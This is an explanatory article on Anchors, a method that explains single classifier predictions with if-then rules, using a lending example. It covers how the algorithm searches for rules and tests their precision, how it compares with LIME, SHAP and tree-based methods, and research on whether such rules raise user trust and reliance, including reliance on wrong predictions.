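# Rule-based explanations of single predictions (Anchors) and user trust, including trust in wrong predictions

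## Background: if-then explanations, trust and reliance

An if-then explanation accounts for one decision of a machine-learning model by naming a condition under which the model nearly always decides the same way. The best-known kind is the anchor. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced it, along with an algorithm that finds such rules for any classifier. People who build explanation tools often hope that a short, readable rule will give users a reason to trust a model. But the algorithm will produce an equally short and readable rule when the model is wrong, so it matters a good deal which predictions users come to trust more.

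### Two ways to explain one prediction

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are lending models that learn from past loans to sort applications into "good loan" and "bad loan". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a lending model on records from Lending Club, an American online lender, and counted a loan as bad if the borrower paid late or defaulted. Their model was an ensemble of 400 decision trees, which classified each loan by adding up the trees' outputs. A person can follow the steps of one decision tree, but can't realistically follow 400 and add up the results to understand why the model classified a particular application as a bad loan.

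Researchers call a model a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but either do not understand how it works inside or choose not to look. Explanation methods that need only inputs and outputs have the practical advantage of working on a model made of 400 decision trees as well as on a neural network. They usually aim for a local explanation, which covers one prediction rather than the whole model. They rely on the idea that even a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave simply on inputs similar to a single case.

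Take an invented applicant with a credit score of 640 on the FICO scale, the usual American measure, which runs from 300 to 850. The model classes her application as a bad loan and the lender turns her down. In fact she would have repaid. (A real lender would never find this out, since someone who gets no loan has nothing to repay.)

One family of local explanations, feature attribution, gives each input a weight. LIME, which the same three researchers published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a different income or a smaller loan, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

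SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes its weights from the Shapley value, a formula in game theory for splitting a team's winnings according to what each member adds. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the output. It then averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The weights add up exactly to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. If the model's average output is a 50% chance of a bad loan and its output for this applicant is 80%, SHAP might divide the 30 points into +33 for her credit score, +4 for the size of the loan and −7 for her income.

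An anchor for the same rejection is "IF credit score is at most 649 THEN bad loan." The applicant is invented, but Ribeiro and colleagues list this rule among the anchors for their lending model. The rule has no weights and requires no arithmetic. Its precision is the share of cases meeting the condition for which the model gives the same answer. The algorithm accepts a rule like this only when there is good statistical evidence that its precision is at least 95%.

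Ribeiro and colleagues claim that the main advantage of rules is that they show where an explanation applies. Feature weights hold near the case they explain, but they do not show how far from it they still hold. In their example, a model judges whether a sentence is favourable. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", which is accurate there, but a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will predict the model's answer wrongly. The anchor for the first sentence requires both "not" and "bad", so it clearly does not apply to the second.

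A rule such as the one about 649 does not show how close the decision was or whether a higher income would have helped. It also does not cover anyone with a score of 650. Ribeiro and colleagues give a different anchor for that range, under which the model predicts a good loan if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000. The credit score alone is enough to determine the prediction at the extremes, but in the middle the model also uses the loan amount.

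### A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction

An explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong. A prediction is correct if it matches the real outcome, such as whether a loan applicant would have repaid, while an explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually treats applicants. Correct and incorrect predictions can each have a faithful or an unfaithful explanation.

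| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation is faithful** | The model rejects nearly everyone with a score up to 649, and the rule describes this. The applicant would have defaulted. | The model rejects nearly everyone with a score up to 649, and the rule describes this. The applicant, with a score of 640, would have repaid. |
| **The explanation is unfaithful** | The model rejected the applicant because of the loan amount, but the explanation names the credit score. The applicant would have defaulted. | The model rejected the applicant because of the loan amount, but the explanation names the credit score. The applicant would have repaid. |

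The most important case here is a faithful rule for a wrong prediction. The rule accurately describes how the model rejects nearly everyone with such a score, but the model is wrong to reject this applicant. This can happen even when the rule has a precision of 100%, because precision measures how often the model makes the same prediction when the rule applies, not whether borrowers repay. To catch the mistake, a loan officer therefore needs information that is not in the rule, for instance that the low score comes from a short credit history and not from missed payments.

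Unfaithful explanations raise a different problem. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) produced them deliberately. Their "system" guessed at random, and a separate algorithm justified each guess with similar past cases rather than anchors. Such explanations mislead because they misdescribe the model. A better explanation method could in principle fix that, but it would not help the applicant with 640, whose explanation is already faithful.

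Sadeghi and colleagues also point out that some outputs are easier to judge unaided than others. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the viewer can spot the error without an explanation. A loan officer can't check a repayment prediction this way, because repayment lies in the future and depends on facts that no application form contains. The officer has little to go on besides the model's output and whatever comes with it, so an explanation can influence the decision more.

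### Why people expected rules to win trust

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on infections by chaining together if-then rules, and they used those rules to explain its reasoning. Its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter on the project, that the explanations grew out of a debugging aid. One of them, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that showing the same rule in English would help justify the program's questions to a physician. By 1975 they had replaced this command with two, WHY and HOW. A physician could type WHY repeatedly to move up the chain of reasoning to its final goal, and use HOW to move down into its branches.

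MYCIN's builders wanted expert systems to explain themselves partly to gain users' trust. They list acceptance and persuasion as reasons for explanation, alongside understanding, debugging and education. They argue that people who have seen how a system reaches its conclusions in several test cases, and who find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it in new ones. When the Stanford group surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey shows what physicians wanted, but it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped them notice bad advice.

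MYCIN's builders also found that the program answered some users' questions poorly. A large group of these failures came from missing "support knowledge", the causal or other links that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its condition. Anchors lack this knowledge too. The rule about 649 does not explain why a low score should lead to default, or why the threshold is 649 rather than 660. Moreover, MYCIN reasoned with the rules it displayed, whereas the lending model need not contain any rule about 649. The anchor is a regularity that an algorithm found by testing the model from outside.

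Later work gave some support to the idea that the missing reasons matter for persuasion. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps taken, a justification of those steps, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes most. An anchor is more like the trace than the justification, because it gives a condition without the grounds for it. But the sample was small, and the study set out to measure changes in belief, which can occur even when the advice is wrong.

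Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) write that users prefer, trust and understand rules better than the alternatives. They cite an experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) on explanations of why a system did one thing and not another, and *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* by Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007). Both studies predate anchors by about a decade, so neither could have tested them.

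The older of the two is decent evidence that people find rules readable, but hardly any evidence that rules make people trust a model. Stumpf and colleagues gave 13 students, none with a background in computer science, printed emails that a program had sorted into folders. One kind of explanation highlighted the rule that had sorted the message, for example that anything from a certain sender goes into "Resume", and listed the program's other rules below it. A second kind listed influential words, and a third showed a similar message. The students rated the rules easiest to understand. They also made three times as many remarks that showed understanding as they did with either of the other kinds, and less than a tenth as many that showed confusion. The researchers found only one remark about trust in all their transcripts, from someone who would "probably" trust the system. The programs also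 differed in accuracy, which complicates the comparison. The one that produced the rules sorted 75% of the emails correctly, against 60% for the one behind the other two kinds of explanation.

### What people report and what they do

The word "trust" covers two different measurements. Stated trust is the trust people report in a questionnaire, while reliance is following the model's output in one's own decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and draws a similar distinction between trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as what people do from case to case.

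Overreliance is following the model's output when it is wrong, as when a loan officer confirms the rejection of the applicant with 640. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right. Raees and Papangelis adopt an earlier definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts every output of a very accurate model will make good decisions but will not meet this demanding standard, because they are not distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

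Sadeghi and colleagues measured both behaviour and stated trust in one experiment. Participants first made their own prediction, for example whether it would rain the next day. They then saw the system's prediction, with or without an explanation, and chose whether to keep or change their answer. The measure of behaviour was how often people switched to the system's answer after disagreeing with it. To measure stated trust, the researchers asked participants at the end to rate statements such as "I trust the system" on a four-point scale. The misleading explanations raised both measures, although the system was right only half the time.

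Stated trust and reliance need not move together. Users rate the system as a whole in a questionnaire at the end of a session, but they choose whether to rely on it one prediction at a time. A loan officer may justifiably report high trust in a model that is right 80% of the time and still accept every one of its errors. Someone who distrusts a system may have to use it anyway. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also express high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, in which case the trust changes none of their decisions. And since most people never learn which of the predictions they accepted were wrong, they cannot account for their overreliance when they rate the system. Stated trust can therefore rise while decisions get better, get worse or stay the same.

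Behaviour can also be misleading, because an officer who agrees with the model's rejection of an applicant might have rejected the applicant without it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people decide before they saw the model's advice. Researchers can then exclude the cases where person and model agreed from the start and compute two rates from the rest: how often people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong and the model was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong. A person who relies on the model appropriately scores high on both.

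### When more acceptance means better decisions, and when it does not

The same change in user behaviour can look like a success or a failure, as an invented example shows. A lending model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. Without a rule, users accept 75% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. With a rule, they accept 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. There are only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong prediction ends up with the correct one.

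| Out of 100 predictions | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| Correct decisions in all | 70 | 77 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 15 |

Correct decisions rise from 70 to 77, but overreliance also rises, from half of the wrong predictions to three quarters. A researcher would therefore recommend the rule if they looked only at accuracy and warn against it if they looked only at overreliance. For the applicant with 640, the rule makes the officer more likely to confirm the mistake.

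The gain in accuracy depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are right, *H* the rate at which users accept right predictions and *F* the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

If the users behave exactly as before but half of the predictions are wrong, their accuracy without the rule is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 62.5%. With the rule it falls to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 57.5%. The rule breaks even when the model is right 62.5% of the time. Above that, anything that increased acceptance of right and wrong predictions by the same amounts would help just as much, even a reassuring logo. A user who accepted all 100 of the original predictions without reading them would get 80 right, three more than the users with the rule.

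What one would like to know is whether the rule made users better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, has a measure for this called d-prime. Imagine that every prediction strikes the user as more or less believable, and that the user accepts those above some cut-off. Right predictions form one bell curve on this scale and wrong ones another. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, d-prime is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero the curves coincide and the user cannot tell the two kinds apart at all. One computes it from the two acceptance rates:

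d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. Without the rule, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67 and Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0, so d-prime is 0.67. With the rule, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, so d-prime is 0.61. A drop that small could easily be noise in a real experiment, but there is certainly no improvement. Users accept more without discriminating better.

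The cut-off did change. It is usually measured by the response bias *c*, which is minus the average of the same two numbers. Zero means no leaning either way, and a negative value means a general leaning towards accepting. In the example, *c* falls from −0.34 to −0.98. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation without the bell curves. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and counts difficulty in telling signals apart as a separate source of loss.

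In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to real decisions, counting only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. The invented example does not exclude cases of initial agreement, so its acceptance rates include people who already agreed with the model. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was correct, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. They leaned towards rejection, unlike the users in the example, and since the AI was right in 77% of cases, they would often have gained by accepting more of its advice. Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions in which people got explanations, including heatmaps and similar examples, and found no clear pattern of better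 discrimination between correct and wrong advice.

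## How the Anchors algorithm finds a rule

What a loan officer can conclude from the rule about 649 depends on how the algorithm found it. To test the rule, the algorithm keeps the applicant's low score, repeatedly replaces everything else in her application, and counts how often the model still predicts a bad loan. The hard part is deciding which rules to test and how many times to call the model for each.

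### The formal definition

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the case and *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction. A rule *A* is a set of conditions, and *A*(*x*) equals 1 if *x* meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The algorithm also needs a perturbation distribution *D*, a source of altered versions *z* of the case. *D*(*z*|*A*) is the same source restricted to versions that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues call *A* an anchor for *x* if *A*(*x*) = 1 and prec(*A*) ≥ τ, where

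prec(*A*) = E[ 1{*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)} ], with *z* drawn from *D*(*z*|*A*).

The term 1{…} is 1 when the model gives *z* the same prediction as *x* and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rule's precision, measured on altered cases. The threshold τ (tau) is usually 0.95. Coverage is the probability that an altered case satisfies the rule in the first place:

cov(*A*) = E[ *A*(*z*) ], with *z* drawn from *D*.

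The true outcome appears in neither formula.

High precision alone is easy to achieve. A rule that repeats every detail of the application has a precision of 1, because only that application satisfies it, but it is useless for anyone else's. The algorithm therefore looks for the widest rule that is precise enough:

maximise cov(*A*) subject to P(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm estimates a rule's precision from samples because nobody can compute it exactly for an arbitrary model. A bad rule may do well in a sample by luck, and δ (delta) is the chance of such a mistake that the user is willing to accept. Trying every rule is also impractical. An application with 12 features allows 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of conditions, and a review with 20 different words allows more than a million.

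### Where the altered cases come from

A rule's precision is always relative to *D*, so the rule's meaning depends partly on how cases are altered. The method of altering them differs between tables, text and images.

For tables, the algorithm first divides each numerical feature into ranges, such as quarters or tenths of the data. A condition then requires a feature to stay in the same range or category as in the case explained. To test the lending rule, the algorithm takes another applicant's row, including income and loan amount, and replaces the credit score with the low one. The rest of the row comes from one real person, so its values usually make sense together, but the low score may not fit them. The threshold of 649 is probably just the edge of a range, so the model's behaviour need not change at exactly that score. The Alan Turing Institute lists such arbitrary thresholds among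 the method's limitations.

For text, a condition requires a word to be present. To test the anchor "not" and "bad" for the sentence "This movie is not bad", the published method keeps those two words and replaces others with words of the same part of speech, preferring those with a similar meaning, so it might try "This book is not bad". Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official code works differently by default. It gives each word outside the rule a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. The resulting sentences can be meaningless, and a model may behave on them in ways it never would on real ones.

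Lopardo and colleagues used this simpler scheme to check whether the method gives sensible answers on models that people already understand. They studied linear text classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and predict "positive" if the total exceeds zero. Each word outside the rule is kept only half the time, so on average it contributes half its weight. Adding a positive word to the rule restores the other half and removes a source of random variation. Both effects tend to make a positive prediction more likely to hold, so words with large positive weights make good conditions. Their proof covers only linear models, which a list of weights would already explain completely.

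For images, the algorithm divides the picture into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), and a condition requires a patch to stay visible. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why the image-recognition network Inception-V3 had labelled a photograph "beagle". They kept some patches of the dog and laid a different picture over everything else. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for images that showed the dog underwater, in the sky or with a human body. They concede that these images are quite unrealistic and that one cannot use the resulting anchors to compare explanations across images.

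Samples that no user would write can still reveal how a system works. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a system that answers questions about pictures. It answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system gave the same answer to one of the altered questions, "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", which shows how little of the question it was using.

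### Adding one condition at a time

The search begins with the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every case. If the model gives nearly every altered case the same prediction, the empty rule is already an anchor with a coverage of 1. The company Seldon warns in the documentation for Alibi, its open-source library of explanation methods, that this is typical of very imbalanced data. If 98% of loans were good and the model predicted "good loan" almost every time, an anchor for that prediction would not need to include any feature of the application.

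Usually the empty rule fails, and the algorithm makes one candidate rule from each condition that is true of the case. Take a second invented applicant, who has a credit score of 670, wants to borrow $8,000 and gets the prediction "good loan". Suppose that the model predicts a good loan for 55% of all altered applications. With the score held between 649 and 699 the share rises to 80%, with the loan held between $5,400 and $10,000 it rises to 65%, and no other condition does better. The simplest version of the algorithm keeps the condition on the score and tries adding each of the others to it. If the two conditions together reach 97%, it has found the two-part rule that Ribeiro and colleagues list for this range of scores. (The percentages are invented.)

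### Spending model calls where the contest is close

The algorithm has to estimate each candidate's precision from samples, and every sample requires a call to the model. Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would waste calls. A hundred may be more than enough to discard a candidate with a precision of 57% when the best candidate has 80%, but far too few to separate 80% from 78%.

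Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler must choose which of several arms to pull, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. Here each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling it means drawing an altered case that satisfies the rule and running the model on it, and the reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same. A gambler normally wants to win as much as possible along the way, but the algorithm only has to identify the best arm. Kaufmann (2014), in *Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure*, illustrates the difference with a medical trial, where a doctor may want either to cure as many patients as possible during the trial or to find the best treatment for later patients.

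Anchors uses a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It puts a lower and an upper bound around each candidate's precision. If the model has agreed with the original prediction in a share *p* of *n* samples, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of *q* for which

*n* × *d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ β, where *d*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

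The function *d* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly an observed share *p* fits a true precision *q*. The level β sets how much misfit the algorithm allows before it rules out a value of *q*, so a higher β gives wider, more cautious bounds.

In each round the algorithm divides the candidates into the current leaders and the rest. It draws new samples only for the leader with the lowest lower bound and the challenger with the highest upper bound, since these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. It stops when the challenger's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε (epsilon) above the leader's lower bound. In an illustration by Kaufmann with six arms (candidates), two arms had 346 and 330 draws, while the other four had between 58 and 120. The main alternative, racing, samples all remaining candidates equally and drops them one by one. Kaufmann and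 Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence in favour of the more selective strategy.

The tolerance matters because it takes many samples to tell apart two rules with nearly equal precision. In Kaufmann's analysis, the number of samples grows with the inverse of Chernoff information, which measures how easily one can tell two probabilities apart. On that measure, separating a precision of 0.90 from one of 0.88 takes about 130 times as many samples as separating 0.90 from 0.60. A user who only wants a good rule gains little from knowing which of two nearly equal rules is better. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) gives a bound for a variant of KL-LUCB in which the tolerance limits each comparison's contribution to the sample count to 2/ε², before constant factors. With ε at 0.1, this limit is 200, compared with roughly 1,950 for separating 0.90 from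 0.88 without the tolerance.

### The acceptance test in numbers

The winner of a round is the best of the candidates, but its precision may still be too low. The algorithm therefore keeps sampling until the lower bound on the rule's precision is above τ or the upper bound is below τ. It accepts the rule only in the first case.

As an example, let τ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and β = ln(1/0.05), or about 3.00, which is the simplest possible level. If the model's prediction stays the same in 196 of 200 samples (98%), *d*(0.98, 0.95) is about 0.0121, and multiplying it by 200 gives about 2.43. This is less than 3.00, so a true precision of 0.95 is still plausible. The exact lower bound is about 0.946, which is below τ, so the rule fails for now. If agreement stays at 98% for another 200 samples (392 of 400), the product doubles to 4.86, the lower bound rises to about 0.958, and the rule passes. A rule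 with no disagreements would pass after 59 samples.

The published bound is stricter than this. The level ln(1/δ) is correct for one rule that someone tests once, with a sample size fixed in advance. But the algorithm compares many rules and checks the results again and again, and each check is another chance for a bad rule to get lucky. Kaufmann gives the level

β = ln(*k* × *K* × *t*^α / δ),

where *K* is the number of candidates, *t* is the number of the round, α is a constant above 1, and *k* is a constant greater than 1 + 1/(α − 1). With 12 candidates, α = 1.1 and *k* = 12, the level starts at about 8.0 and rises slowly from there. At that level even 392 of 400 is not enough, and a rule with 98% agreement needs more than 650 samples to pass.

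The software people use can be more lenient. By default, Seldon's source code for Alibi accepts a rule if the observed agreement is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. The function also keeps only one candidate per round by default, and then uses the simple level in the acceptance test. Agreement in 190 of 200 samples would then be enough for a τ of 0.95. This is decent evidence that the precision is above 90%, but not that it is above 95%. The "precision: 0.95" shown next to a rule may be an observed average rather than a lower bound.

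### Keeping several candidates and choosing the widest

A search that keeps only the best rule in each round can't undo an early mistake. It also stops at the shortest rule it finds, which may not be the one that covers the most cases. Suppose one narrow condition is sufficient alone but covers only 5% of applicants, while two broad conditions, each true of half the applicants, are sufficient together and cover 25%. The search would return the narrow rule.

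Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which carries several candidates forward. In every round it extends each candidate by one condition, and KL-LUCB selects the ten most precise of the resulting rules. The algorithm applies the acceptance test to these and keeps the widest rule that has passed so far. It then continues, because a longer rule from another branch may be wider. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the algorithm can discard any candidate that is no wider than the best rule found. The search ends when no candidates remain. Lopardo and colleagues report that the default code for text also departs from this by looking for the shortest rule instead of the widest.

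Ribeiro and colleagues used the following settings. Alibi has different names for some of them, and confusingly uses "tau" for the tolerance.

| Setting | Value in 2018 | What it controls | Name in Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.95 | The precision a rule must reach | threshold |
| δ | 0.05 | The accepted chance of error | delta |
| ε | 0.1 | The tolerance when choosing between candidates | tau |
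| *B* | 10 | The number of candidates kept per round | beam_size |

They did not study how sensitive the rules are to these values. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes with these values.

The search can always find a valid rule unless the conditions are ranges, because a rule that matches the case exactly is always valid. With ranges, two applicants can fall into the same range on every feature and still get different predictions, so even the longest possible rule may miss the precision threshold. According to Alibi's documentation, the library then returns the best rule that did not qualify. Even when a valid rule exists, it can be long and cover few other cases if the case is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues show a man whom their model placed in the group earning more than $50,000 a year with a probability of only 57%. His anchor has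 nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country, and it applies to hardly anyone else.

The algorithm tests its rules on altered cases, but Ribeiro and colleagues also checked them on real ones, using three types of model and three datasets, about income, loans and whether released prisoners were arrested again. On cases not used to train the models or make the rules, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was below 95% in only two of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage varied far more. The average anchor covered 28.6% of cases for one of the lending models but 1.1% for the neural network that predicted rearrest.

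### Choosing a few anchors to show

With coverage this low, one anchor reveals little about the model as a whole, and several anchors picked at random may describe the same region. Submodular pick is a procedure for choosing a small set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. It first takes the anchor that covers the most cases in a validation set, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining cases until it has the number of anchors the user wants.

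Suppose one anchor covers 300 of 1,000 applicants, another covers 280, of whom 250 are among the 300, and a third covers 150 different applicants. The procedure picks the first and third, which together cover 450 people. The first and second would have covered only 330. "Submodular" refers to the diminishing returns in this problem, meaning that an anchor never adds more cases to a set of anchors than it would add to part of that set. For problems of this kind, greedy selection is guaranteed to cover at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would cover.

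In the rearrest data, the average anchor for the boosted-tree model covered 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about half. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained the second figure by simulating a user who applies every rule perfectly, so it is an upper limit on the share of cases a real reader could cover with those ten rules.

### Other ways to make a local rule

Several other methods also explain a single prediction with a rule, but they derive the rule from a decision tree. LORE, which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published in 2018, uses a genetic algorithm to create artificial neighbours of the case. It combines and mutates altered cases until many receive the same prediction as the original case and many receive a different one. It then trains a small decision tree to imitate the model on these neighbours. The case's path through the tree becomes the rule,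 and nearby paths to other predictions show what would have to change.

Local foil trees, which Jasper van der Waa, Marcel Robeer and colleagues proposed in the same year, explain a prediction by contrasting it with a chosen alternative, called the foil. If an applicant asks why she was classed as a bad loan rather than a good one, the foil is "good loan". The method samples cases similar to hers, has the model label them, and trains a decision tree to separate the foil from all other outcomes. It then compares her position in the tree with the nearest one that leads to "good loan" and reports only the conditions that differ, for example that her score is below 650. An anchor instead gives conditions sufficient to keep the prediction, which may include features that would not need to change to get a different one.

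A decision tree needs only one batch of samples, whereas Anchors draws new samples for each rule it tests. However, a rule taken from a tree describes the tree, so it is accurate about the model only where the tree imitates the model well. *ReasonX* (2026), which also derives its rules from a decision tree, compares them with Anchors rules on 100 test cases. The ReasonX rules had higher precision and coverage on average, while the Anchors rules were shorter. But Anchors returned a rule for every case, and ReasonX can return none when its tree is not confident enough. The ReasonX averages may therefore leave out the hardest cases and overstate the advantage of trees.

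### Recent work on speed, conflicts and guarantees

Sampling becomes slow when the model is a large language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, judged whether film reviews were positive. An explanation for gradient-boosted trees predicting income took 0.18 seconds.

Yu and colleagues speed up the search by reusing earlier work. For each case explained, the program stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8 from partway through the search. When a similar case comes along, it swaps each condition for the closest match in the new case and continues the search from there. For example, if the stored rule for one favourable review included "best", the program might start from "nice" in the next. This reduced the average time for Llama to 59 seconds, about a ninth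 of what it had been. For the other models in the main comparison, the program was between 1.7 and 2.1 times as fast as before. Llama's rules became somewhat longer, with 5.4 conditions on average instead of 4.3, and their coverage dropped from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues report using a δ of 0.6, which they call the default, although Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. Taken literally, a δ of 0.6 means the program needs only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold, so the times may not carry over to stricter settings.

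Anchors can also contradict each other. One rule might predict a bad loan for anyone with a low score, and another a good loan for anyone with a high income who wants to borrow little. An applicant may satisfy both. Each rule can still have a precision of 95% if such applicants are among its exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, because anchors have high precision and submodular pick favours anchors that overlap little. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on the three datasets with four types of model and found conflicting anchors in every combination, so high precision alone does not prevent conflicts. The paper compared all the anchors for the validation cases, not a selected few, so submodular pick might still remove many of the conflicts.

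Some researchers want to replace statistical evidence with proof. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) criticises Anchors because it does not guarantee that a rule is correct or as short as possible, and uses formal logic to derive rules that provably hold. Such proofs require describing the model's inner workings in logical formulas, so they are not available for a model that one can only query.

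The gap between 95% and 100% precision matters for a theoretical reason. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and some coverage always narrows down what the model could be, however complicated the model is. Other anchors do so only if the model can be assumed to belong to a restricted class. Sampling can never establish a precision of exactly 1. Even if the model agrees in 1,000 samples out of 1,000, the lower bound at the simple level is 0.997, and any remaining exceptions could be anywhere within the rule.

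## What an anchor says about a model and what it leaves open

A loan officer can conclude from the anchor about 649 that if an applicant's credit score is at most 649, the model will almost certainly predict a bad loan, whatever the rest of the application looks like. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) calls this a statement of probabilistic sufficiency and likens it to semifactual, or "even if", explanations. For example, even if the applicant with a score of 640 had earned more or asked for a smaller loan, the model would very probably still have rejected her. The officer can also quickly see whether the rule applies to the next applicant.

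### Enough for the prediction, but perhaps not required

A condition can be enough for a prediction without being required for it. Suppose the lending model also predicts a bad loan for nearly everyone who earns less than $20,000 and wants to borrow more than $30,000, and the applicant with a score of 640 is one of them. Two anchors then fit her case, but the algorithm returns only one. If it returns the rule about her score and she spends two years raising the score to 700, the model will still reject her. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that SHAP always gives a case exactly one explanation, while a case may have several valid anchors.

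The rule does not rank its conditions either. One anchor for the income model of Ribeiro and colleagues predicts more than $50,000 a year for married people in the United States who work more than 45 hours a week. A reader can't tell which of the three conditions matters most, or whether the model would have predicted less for a similar person in Canada. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that give each feature a weight, treats anchors as a boundary case because they provide no such weights. Like MYCIN's rules, an anchor also doesn't explain why its conditions matter.

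An anchor also leaves open what the model does with everyone else. Let *p* be the rule's precision, *c* its coverage and *b* the share of all cases that get the prediction in question. Outside the rule, the share that gets this prediction is

(*b* − *c* × *p*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose the rule about 649 covers a quarter of applicants with a precision of 97%. If the model predicts a bad loan for half of all applicants, it does so for about 34% of those with higher scores, so a low score makes a large difference. If it predicts a bad loan for 90% of all applicants, it does so for about 88% of those with higher scores, so a low score makes little difference. The rule, its precision and its coverage are the same in both cases, so a reader also needs *b* to tell them apart. Even *b* gives only an average for the people outside the rule.

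### Precision and correctness

Precision only compares the model's predictions with each other, so it doesn't show whether the explained prediction is true. To relate precision to correctness, let *q* be the share of covered cases whose true outcome matches the model's prediction for the explained case. For the rule about 649, *q* is the share of covered applicants who default.

Let *a* be the share of covered applicants for whom the model predicts a bad loan and who do default. The model is also right when it predicts a good loan and the applicant repays. The share of such applicants is 1 − *p* − *q* + *a*, because *p* and *q* both include *a*, and subtracting both removes it twice. Therefore

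accuracy within the rule = *a* + (1 − *p* − *q* + *a*) = 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*a*.

The overlap *a* can't be larger than *p* or *q*, and it can't be smaller than 0 or *p* + *q* − 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|*p* + *q* − 1| ≤ accuracy within the rule ≤ 1 − |*p* − *q*|.

Here is an invented set of 1,000 applicants with scores up to 649:

| | Applicant defaults | Applicant repays | Total |
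|---|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts a bad loan** | 600 | 370 | 970 |
| **Model predicts a good loan** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

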